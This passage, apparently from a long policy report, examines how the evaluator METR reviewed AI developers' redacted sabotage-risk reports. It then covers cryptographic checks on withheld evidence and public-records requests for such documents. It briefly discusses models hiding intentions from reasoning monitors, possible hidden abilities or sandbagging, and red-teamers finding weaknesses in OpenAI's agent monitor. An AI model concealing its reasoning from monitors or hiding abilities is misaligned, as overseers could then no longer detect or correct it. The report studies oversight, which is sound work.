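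Security is harder, because an organisation that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer made it, and they use a codename even among themselves. METR (2026) has reported two incidents. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and used up a lot of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody got sensitive information in either case, but it called both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. A developer could reasonably consider these incidents when deciding how much to hand over.

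METR has worked under several versions of these terms:

| Review | What METR worked from | What readers learned about the redactions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, written answers, one formal staff interview | Whether METR agreed with them, and which ones mattered |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to more than two dozen questions | How many there were, and whether the labels were accurate |
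| Four companies, May 2026 | Their strongest internal models and non-public information | Only those that METR judged highly relevant |
| Research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data, about fifteen interviews | That they covered most of the best evidence, with a table of the topics |

### The pilot review

Anthropic sent METR a draft of its pilot report on August 20, 2025, along with the redactions it planned and the text it meant to put in their place. The draft argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, which means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help to cause a catastrophe. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators applied four tests to the redactions:

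- Scope: how much the company removed, and what kind of information it was.
- Justification: whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave.
- Balance: whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's.
- Materiality: whether any redaction bore on METR's own disagreements with the report.

METR found that the redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains models, how one generation differs from the next, and the state of its internal research. METR vouched that Anthropic had marked each redaction in place, which gave readers some assurance that the rest of the text was intact.

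METR asked for one change. Anthropic had redacted its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that Opus 4.1 was close to Opus 4. The report's conclusions relied on both claims. At METR's suggestion, the published version mentions that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of how much more effective computing power went into Opus 4, and gives some details of how Opus 4.1 differs. METR agreed that the estimate itself, which it had not been able to verify, should stay private.

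The most useful part of the review was an "assurance checklist", which had little to do with redaction. In it, METR listed assumptions it needed to make and asked Anthropic to confirm or reject each one and explain why. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. Another was that there was no known reason for the model's written reasoning to look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic's answers remain private. METR asked for staff to be able to read them, then set out to interview employees who had not read them to see whether their accounts matched.

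By the time of publication METR had managed one such interview and found no substantial inconsistency. That is very little evidence. If one employee in ten would notice a particular false answer, one interview with a randomly chosen employee has a 10% chance of catching it. Fifteen interviews would have about a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵). The actual odds could be better, because METR was looking for people who knew the subject, or worse, because Anthropic had asked for volunteers.

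The written questions turned up a mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. This mattered because the report relied on monitors that read the reasoning, and a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It seems the company had been wrong without knowing it, and an outside reader of the finished report would have had no reason to ask about it.

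Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement, and changed nothing. METR understood that Anthropic would check only for leaked secrets, but that understanding was informal, so it depended on Anthropic's restraint. METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of its review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, largely because Anthropic had dealt with the others.

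### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

METR applied the same four tests to Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, which had been on the market for some weeks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the version Anthropic shared on March 3, 2026. Scope was easy to establish because the report had five redactions, each with a footnote.

METR accepted Anthropic's reasons for the redactions but questioned some of the wording. Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions "intellectual property protection", but METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. The fifth was labelled "public safety reasons", and METR thought "public safety and operational security reasons" would be more accurate.

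The choice of label can have legal consequences. California's SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets from the documents it covers, but does not mention information that is only commercially sensitive. "Public safety" also sounds more selfless than "operational security", which suggests that the company was partly protecting itself. Readers who see only a black box and a label can't tell whether a different label would be more accurate.

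On balance, METR thought that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, though Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. METR reported that the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it objected that the evidence on the limits of the model's abilities came mainly from a small survey of Anthropic's own staff.

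Information that Anthropic gave METR privately affected the review more than the redacted passages did. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. METR first rated the information about this scan as a significant problem, then as a minor one after seeing more results. It told readers that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that people at Anthropic had done a basic check of those. METR also disclosed that some tests of the model's ability to carry out hidden side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than the figure in Anthropic's report.

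But METR also dropped one criticism because of "some information" about why the new model refused fewer safety-research tasks. It did not describe that information, so readers have to trust that it was convincing. On another claim, that Anthropic's training was unlikely to give a model dangerous goals, METR moved from "mostly agree" in its review of the February version to "agree" in March. It is hard to tell from the ratings alone how much of this change came from a better report rather than private persuasion.

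METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave these private answers out of its report. The four tests apply to marked redactions, so a company can pass all of them by leaving material out instead of blacking it out. Something like this happened with the research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had no specific redactions it wanted METR to comment on. The section still relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, which it only summarized. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published more of this evidence.

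METR could still criticize the argument. On May 8, METR (2026) published its view that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

### A report on four companies

In METR's next project, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their strongest internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved which of its non-public facts METR could use. METR then wrote the public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

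The public report did not need the companies' approval. METR showed them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made small corrections. This was a clear improvement on earlier arrangements, but METR made two concessions that weakened the result.

The first was the option to leave without the public finding out, which each company had until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers know that four companies stayed, but not whether any others left. A company with poor safeguards would have had the most reason to leave, so the four may look better than the industry as a whole. Even if no company left, the option could have affected the report, because METR knew that a company it upset could leave and withdraw its evidence.

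The other concession was that METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admitted that this judgment was subjective and that the companies had removed a number of interesting details without any note in the text. The report therefore opens with a statement that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. Someone reading quickly could easily take this to mean that there were hardly any redactions.

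METR openly explained why it accepted these terms. Its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It stood by its conclusions but wanted clearer standards for what companies must disclose in future assessments.

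### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November 2026 assessment examined one company, Anthropic, in much more depth. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens (units of model use), which METR used mostly to analyse data.

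METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the change came from AI doing some of the research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably making progress on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or near 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The team was not unanimous, as Brinsa notes, but most members estimated "about twice".

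Readers can follow part of the reasoning. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4.

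From these figures alone, a careful reader would conclude that Anthropic had probably sped up, but might well doubt that it had doubled its pace. A speed-up of 1.1 times would be small. METR's confidence in "about twice" therefore depended on other evidence it had seen, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld evidence in METR's table includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The table at least lets readers see which questions to ask. For instance, whether AI research will keep accelerating depends heavily on bottlenecks, so a reader interested in next year's progress can see that the most relevant evidence is missing. METR wrote that the redactions left the public relying on its judgement more than would be ideal.

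Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to Brinsa. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

METR also disclosed some awkward facts about the process. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One METR employee had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the employee's work. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. These facts don't prove that the conclusions are wrong, but under the terms of the May report,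 the public might never have learned that a check was dropped.

The same access let METR review the research section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That second finding was probably unwelcome to Anthropic, which makes METR's agreement about the low risk more credible than it would be alone.

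### Evaluators with desks in the building

On October 15, shortly before the assessment ended, Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement, under which it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

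Evaluators who work this way are more likely to find something the company forgot or chose not to mention, because the company doesn't choose every document they see. The arrangement also reduces the security problem, because the most sensitive evidence can stay on Anthropic's machines. However, a company can usually see what people do on its equipment, so employees may hesitate to use it to tell evaluators something unwelcome. Evaluators should also have a way to talk to staff that doesn't use the company's systems.

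Anthropic has published criteria for choosing evaluators. They need expertise in testing frontier models, and they should be independent, with no shares in the company or financial dependence on it. Anthropic named two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and said it was in early discussions with more organisations, including Hugging Face.

Using several reviewers makes sense because no single body can judge every kind of redaction. SecureBio, which designed the virology test that many developers use, is well placed to say whether a blacked-out laboratory detail is really hazardous. METR is better placed to judge evidence about how fast AI research is moving. The public can fairly easily check that a nonprofit funded by donations meets the criterion of financial independence. This is harder to check for Accenture, a large consulting firm that has thousands of clients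 and sells advice on technology. Readers would need to know what other business it does with Anthropic and how much that business is worth.

Evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, which may become an evaluator itself, EconoTimes reports. A second team can run a repeatable test and compare the results, so the public has to take less on trust. Evaluators can also produce their own evidence instead of reading the company's. In autumn 2026, METR reported that one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and had found new weaknesses. OpenAI then said it had patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified the patches, according to Bot Mutiny.

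Anthropic's quickest reviewer was its own model, Claude, which criticized the draft of the August 2026 report for blacking out a whole incident. Claude can read far more in 24 minutes than six people can in a month, and Anthropic could repeat this check on every draft, early enough to restore a passage.

The review is a good editing tool, but it is weak evidence for outsiders and shouldn't count as an outside opinion. Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions and decided what it could read. The report was also partly about how Claude models behave, so a flaw that made the models less honest might have affected the review too. Publishing the criticism counts in Anthropic's favour, but the public can't know how many other drafts or prompts the company tried. The review would be stronger evidence if METR wrote the instructions and chose the files, and if another developer's model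 did the same job so that METR could compare the two reviews.

### Goodwill, and the case for publishing the evidence

METR depends on the companies for access, though not for money. No law obliges Anthropic to let METR in, and without access METR could evaluate very little. This dependence can affect its work, as it did in the May report, where METR left out some unflattering claims, avoided comparisons and accepted redactions that it might otherwise have contested.

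An endorsement is less informative when the reviewer depends on the developer's goodwill for access. Suppose a reviewer endorses 90% of sound reports and 50% of unsound ones. A reader who thought a report equally likely to be sound or unsound should raise the chance that it is sound to 64% after an endorsement (0.9 ÷ 1.4). If fear of losing access leads the reviewer to endorse 80% of unsound reports, the figure is only 53%, and the reader has learned almost nothing from the endorsement. Criticism from such a reviewer is still informative, because a reviewer worried about access has little reason to publish a criticism it can't defend.

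METR's record suggests that the pressure is real but not overwhelming. METR harshly criticized Anthropic's February report in May, and in August Anthropic gave it the deepest access METR had yet described. In November METR announced that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence. But Anthropic is only one company, and perhaps the one most willing to hear criticism. All five reviews on METR's list concern Anthropic, so the developer that opened its reports to METR has received nearly all of the published complaints. A rival that saw this might decide to stay closed. This is a good argument for compulsory outside review, since companies could not avoid criticism by refusing to take part.

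Cotra's objection that outsiders should be able to read the evidence for themselves would stand even if METR were perfectly independent. In the November assessment, for example, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. METR's team disagreed about the main estimate, and honesty alone doesn't settle that kind of question. A dozen economists or computer scientists with no stake in Anthropic might have read the same data and estimated 1.4, or 3.

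Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the opposing view, preferring fewer redactions but accepting them if there would otherwise have been no report. That seems right about November, because without the assessment the public would have had Anthropic's statement that the speed-up was below two, and no outside estimate based on internal data. Anthropic also let METR use scores for unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that the pace had barely changed.

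The redacted version also gave outsiders enough information to draw a conclusion that Anthropic had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who did not work on the project and had not seen the unredacted text, compared the public assessment with the threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. That threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. That week Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models.

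A qualified verdict is better than none, provided that the reviewer can state how much is missing and whether it matters. The argument is weaker when companies use it to justify redacting more. Anthropic might well have granted the same access with somewhat fewer redactions, and outsiders don't know how hard METR pushed. A verdict can also be worse than none if the terms of the review hide the reviewer's caveats, as the May terms could have done, because readers will then trust it too much.

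METR and Anthropic could partly answer Cotra's objection without publishing trade secrets. METR could report how its team divided and what each side found persuasive, which would show readers where the judgement was close. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the same evidence and write a separate opinion, so readers could at least see whether the two teams agree. It could also give ranges instead of exact figures. Anthropic says it withheld the details because they could speed up other developers, so the case for secrecy should weaken as those developers catch up. METR and Anthropic could agree on a date, perhaps a year after publication, to review the table row by row and release whatever no longer helps a rival.

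## Proving a claim about withheld material by technical means

If METR and Anthropic release some of the withheld evidence in a year's time, readers will want to know that nobody edited it before then. A human reviewer could vouch for that, but cryptography lets anyone check it. Related methods can show that a secret model got its published score on a secret test, or that a particular model wrote a particular answer. Each method proves only a narrow claim, and a safety report contains many claims that none of them can prove.

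### Fingerprints for secret documents

A hash function is a public procedure that turns any text into a short string of characters, called a hash or fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from its fingerprint or to find two texts with the same fingerprint. A developer can therefore publish the fingerprint of a secret document now and the document later, a method cryptographers call a hash commitment. Anyone can then compute the fingerprint of the released document and check that it matches the one published earlier.

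Suppose a developer decides to treat its model as dangerous if it scores above 50% on a virology test. It doesn't want the model to learn the threshold from training data, so it publishes only the fingerprint of the sentence "Our threshold is 50%." The model then scores 52%. If the developer claimed that the sentence was "Our threshold is 60%", that sentence's fingerprint wouldn't match the published one.

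The developer has made a mistake, though, because the sentence is easy to guess. An outsider could compute the fingerprints of "Our threshold is 0%", "Our threshold is 1%" and so on up to 100%, and one of the 101 would match. A laptop could do this in well under a second. The developer should add a long random value to the sentence before computing the fingerprint. With 32 random characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, there are 16³² versions of every sentence, or about 3 × 10³⁸. A machine trying a trillion a second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all. The developer keeps the random value secret and releases it with the sentence after the test.

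The developer could still cheat by publishing two fingerprints, one for 50% and one for 60%, and later revealing only the document that suits it. To prevent this, the developer has to publish every fingerprint in one list and account for all of them. A fingerprint also doesn't show when the developer made it, unless someone outside the company saved a copy at the time. Nor does it show whether the document is true.

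The method would suit redacted reports well because a developer could publish a separate fingerprint for each passage it cuts, each with its own random value, and later release one passage without the others. In California, SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, and a fingerprint would also let the attorney general check that the text a developer kept is the original.

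### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

Anthropic uses hash commitments on a large scale for software flaws that its models find. More than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Describing them would have helped attackers, so Anthropic published hashes instead.

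Anthropic's (2026) dashboard had 7,349 entries as of its November 2 update. By then the company had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, and it knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws. An entry shows only a fingerprint and a date until Anthropic notifies the maintainers. The severity ratings then appear, and the project's name appears only when the waiting period for a fix ends.

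Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each fingerprint, including the flaw's location in the code, the steps to reproduce it and a second fingerprint, of the program that demonstrates the attack. The list doesn't include a random value. Leaving it out is probably safe, because nobody could guess a detailed technical description word for word, and the attack program's fingerprint works much like a random value for anyone who doesn't have the program. The fingerprint of a blacked-out figure in a risk report would not have this protection, because someone could guess the figure and check it against the fingerprint.

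Anthropic never removes a fingerprint from the ledger. If it edits a finding, it adds an entry for the new version and marks the old one as withdrawn, so it can't quietly drop a commitment. The dates are weaker evidence because they come from Anthropic's own records, and the company acknowledges that a date can be earlier than the day it computed the fingerprint or first listed it.

Readers also cannot tell from an unopened entry whether the finding is new or important. In November Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings. The security firm VulnCheck noticed several entries for flaws that seemed to have been patched before Anthropic reported them, so the maintainers may already have known about them.

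### Testing a secret model with secret questions

A tester who sends questions to a company's model reveals them to the company, which may later train the model on them. The company could give the tester the model's weights instead, but it would risk losing its most valuable asset. With a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor, the two sides can run the test without revealing the questions or the weights to each other.

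The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise signatures made with it. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the owner of the computer can't read it. It also computes a fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs that fingerprint. Before sending data, a person can check the signature, compare the fingerprint with that of the software they expect, and refuse to send it if the two differ.

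Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turned this into a procedure for safety tests:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The auditor and the developer check the enclave's signed fingerprint, then send it the test and the model in encrypted form.
3. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the fingerprints of the model and the test to one overall result, which goes into a public log.
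4. When people later use the model, it runs in another enclave, which refuses to start unless the model's fingerprint matches the log.

The last step matters because otherwise a developer could have a cautious model tested and sell a different one.

The Cambridge team tried this with a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar machine without one, and $0.12 on a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, mostly because this type of enclave couldn't use a GPU. The team also had to compress the model to fit it in the enclave. The compressed version answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version.

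*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which add less than 5% to the computation. The British AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tried an enclave in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that this trial used only public material. The model was GPT-2, and the test was five rows of a public biology dataset.

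In August 2026 Google announced a trial that used real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that no model had processed before, from a reserve held by the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The questions covered weapons, cyber attacks and self-harm, among other subjects. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore. Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, and the testers couldn't see the weights. Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the trial is evidence that the method works but doesn't show whether the model is safe.

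Both sides also had secret code, and either could have hidden an instruction in it to copy the other's data out of the enclave. OpenMined's software guards against this by letting hidden code use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send anything out. But Google's model relied on in-house code that would have taken too much work to rewrite, so nobody could check all of it against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's report.

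These gaps matter more in this trial than they would with another host. An enclave's protection assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't work together against its users. Here the cloud provider, Google, also owned the model, so it was the company that wasn't supposed to see the questions. The arrangement protects well against an accidental leak into training data, which was its main purpose, but less well against a deliberate attempt by Google to see the questions. Researchers have also found several attacks on enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on different makers' hardware so that readers can choose which maker to trust, but then breaking the security of one chip would be enough to leak the secrets.

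Even a flawless enclave shows only that a certain model got a certain result on a certain test. The test may have been too easy, or the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw out the model's full ability. A developer can also choose which results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite research showing that one leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. An enclave could have correctly signed all 27 results. Logging every run would prevent this as long as the developer had no other way to practise on the test, so the tester has good reason to keep the questions secret.

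The trial used one GPU, while the largest models need many working together. Trask and colleagues think that legal agreements and code review now slow these tests more than computing costs do. NIST, the US standards agency, has agreed to use OpenMined's software in its research on AI evaluation, which may help to standardise the agreements and the code review.

### Proving which model gave an answer

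A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ben is colour-blind and holds a red ball and a green ball. Ana wants to convince him that they differ in colour without telling him which is red. Ben puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks Ana whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, Ana could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If she is right every time, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

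To prove a claim about an AI model, the developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights. When the model answers a question, the developer records the whole calculation and encodes the record so that any wrong step would corrupt much of the encoded version. A fingerprint of the record then selects a few random places for the developer to open, so the developer can't pick places that avoid an error. Random masking keeps the opened places from revealing the weights.

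Anthropic published a system of this kind, FlashProve, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, a change users can't reliably detect from the answers. It adds that such proofs could help check whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI. Solberg's *Sable* (2026), published the same month, describes a rival system from the company MoonMath.ai.

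| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Time to prove, compared with running the model | 71 to 93 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB |
| Time to check a proof | About 17 seconds | About 19 seconds |
| Part of the answer it covers | One token, by default | The whole answer |
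| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overhead ratios use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable has the lower overhead. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public, because roughly 19,000 of its proofs would reveal the weights. Proving times have fallen quickly. 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same Llama model and 17.7 hours to check the proof, although it ran on a much smaller machine. FlashProve is still a research prototype.

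FlashProve proves something narrower than "this model wrote this answer". By default, it checks only that one token is the model's most likely continuation of the 1,024 tokens before it. An optional setting checks every token by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that models usually make between likely words, and it accepts an answer that someone has cut short as if it were complete.

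The proof also covers a modified version of the model, not the original. Ordinary models calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding varies slightly between machines, so FlashProve and Sable use versions rewritten in whole numbers. FlashProve's version picked a different next token from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A developer relying on such proofs would have to test and sell the rewritten version, or show that the differences don't affect safety.

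*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks random samples of the original model's calculation instead of a stand-in's, within a tolerance for rounding. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computing for every answer and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% would take 6.6 times as many samples, and the work of proving would increase roughly in proportion.

In a safety report, the limit of one token would matter least for a multiple-choice test, where a single letter can be the whole answer. FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one GPU, so a test of 200 questions, each about 1,000 tokens long, would take around half an hour (200 × 1,024 ÷ 111 ≈ 1,845 seconds). That is fast enough for a developer to prove that its published score came from the model it committed to. But FlashProve hides the weights, not the prompts, so anyone checking the proof would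 see the questions. A test of a long task, such as breaking into a computer system over several hours, would take far more computation to prove.

### One test, checked from start to finish

The invented developer with the 50% threshold could combine these methods. It would publish a fingerprint of the threshold combined with a random value, in a log that a third party keeps. A government institute would write the questions and run them on the model in an enclave that the developer doesn't host. After the test, the developer would release the threshold and the random value, and customers could use signed statements or proofs to check that they were getting the tested model. Outsiders would then know that the threshold was set before the test and that the score was genuine, without seeing the questions.

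Even with a cryptographic proof that a reported figure is correct, readers would still have to judge whether a virology quiz is a sensible measure of danger and whether the developer had left out a risk altogether. If Anthropic had attached such a proof to every figure in its February 2026 report, readers would still not have learned that the biology filters were off on its contractor platforms.

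## Asking regulators and companies for the withheld documents

Outside reviews and cryptographic checks happen only when a developer agrees to them, but journalists, researchers and legislators can ask for withheld material without that agreement. Public records laws require government bodies to answer such requests, but each law has exemptions, and AI documents often fall under several at once. These laws don't cover private companies. A legislature can still demand papers from a company, but when a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for some in November 2026, the company refused within a week.

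### Finding a public body that has a copy

A requester first has to work out which public body, if any, holds the document. A request about CAISI's work goes to the US Department of Commerce. The British AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the AI Office is part of the European Commission. Requests about SB 53 filings go to California's Office of Emergency Services.

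Some requests have almost no chance of succeeding. A 1959 law lets the National Security Agency, which sets the threshold for covered models, refuse to disclose almost anything about its activities. Results from testing AI models on nuclear weapons topics are usually Restricted Data, which officials can't release under any records law.

An agency may also have read a document without keeping it. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the US Supreme Court held that a private research group's data were not federal records because no agency had obtained them, even though the government had paid for the research and had a right to obtain the data. Officials may therefore read a risk report at the developer's office and leave it there. This protects the report from hackers, but it also means that requesters can ask only for the officials' own notes under the records law.

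An agency's own documents are often better to request than a developer's. They include test results, emails, and the agreements that set out what a developer may withhold. Releasing the terms of an agreement would hardly help an attacker, and it would show outsiders whether the government is free to criticize the company.

### Choosing the law

Four laws cover most of the bodies that receive developers' safety information.

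| | US Freedom of Information Act | California Public Records Act | EU Regulation 1049/2001 | UK Freedom of Information Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer due | 20 working days | 10 days | 15 working days | 20 working days |
| Protection for company secrets | Strong if the company keeps them private | SB 53 filings are exempt outright | Strong, unless an overriding public interest favours release | Depends partly on the public interest |
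| First appeal | The agency | A state court | The Commission | The department |
| Next appeal | A federal court | A higher state court | The EU's General Court or the Ombudsman | The information regulator, then a tribunal |

Agencies often miss these deadlines, and in the United States a requester can then go straight to court. In the EU, a requester has only 15 working days after a refusal to ask the Commission to reconsider. In Britain, appealing to the regulator is free, so it is worth trying even when it is unlikely to succeed.

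Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to see the Commission's documents, including those it received from companies. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it obtains under the act. The Commission may well argue that the two laws together create a general presumption against release, like the one EU courts have accepted for state aid and merger files. If the courts agreed, the Commission could withhold a developer's risk report without reviewing it page by page. The requester would then have to show a specific public interest in releasing that document, and general appeals to transparency seldom succeed.

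The British act's exemption for information likely to endanger anyone's health or safety suits a dangerous laboratory method well. Officials must weigh the public interest before using this exemption or the one for commercial interests. They don't have to do so for information that came from, or relates to, GCHQ or another security body. Information that a developer supplied in confidence also has strong protection.

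### What US agencies can withhold

The exemption US requesters are most likely to meet covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from outside the government. Before 2019, many courts let agencies use it only if release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each shop received from the national food stamp programme. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

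The ruling suits AI developers well, since they keep unpublished test results private and share them with agencies on confidential terms. But Congress amended the act in 2016 so that an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. A federal appeals court applied this rule to company information in *Seife v. FDA* (2022), and took the relevant harm to be harm to the company's commercial interests. A requester could argue that releasing an old test score would no longer harm a company that has since retired the model.

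The exemption is also harder to apply to information the agency produced itself. If CAISI runs its own test on a model, the result didn't come from the developer, although a report on the test may contain details that did. Another exemption protects internal drafts and discussions, so it is better to request final results.

Classified information has its own exemption. Judges can examine whether officials classified a document properly, but they usually defer to officials' predictions about harm to national security.

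The US exemption for danger to life covers only records that an agency compiled for law enforcement, so a CAISI test of a model's knowledge of viruses might not qualify. If an official found an unclassified detail in a developer's file that could help someone make a pathogen, the official would probably have to withhold it as confidential commercial information, and the requester would never learn that the real concern was safety. A page blacked out under the commercial exemption may therefore contain more than business secrets.

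US agencies normally have to warn a company before releasing information that it marked as confidential, and the company can sue to stop them. Developers can therefore argue in private for more redactions, while the requester, who hasn't seen the document, can't answer them.

### Wording the request

Broad requests are easy to refuse. A British government department can turn down a request that would cost more than £600 to answer, which the rules treat as 24 hours of work. A hypothetical request for "all documents about testing AI models for biological risks" would quickly pass that limit, and most of what officials found would be exempt.

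Officials can decline to answer even a modest question if it involves naming companies. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a written parliamentary question about whether the British institute had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who answered, declined to give "a running commentary" on models the institute was testing.

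A request to the same department could avoid that objection:

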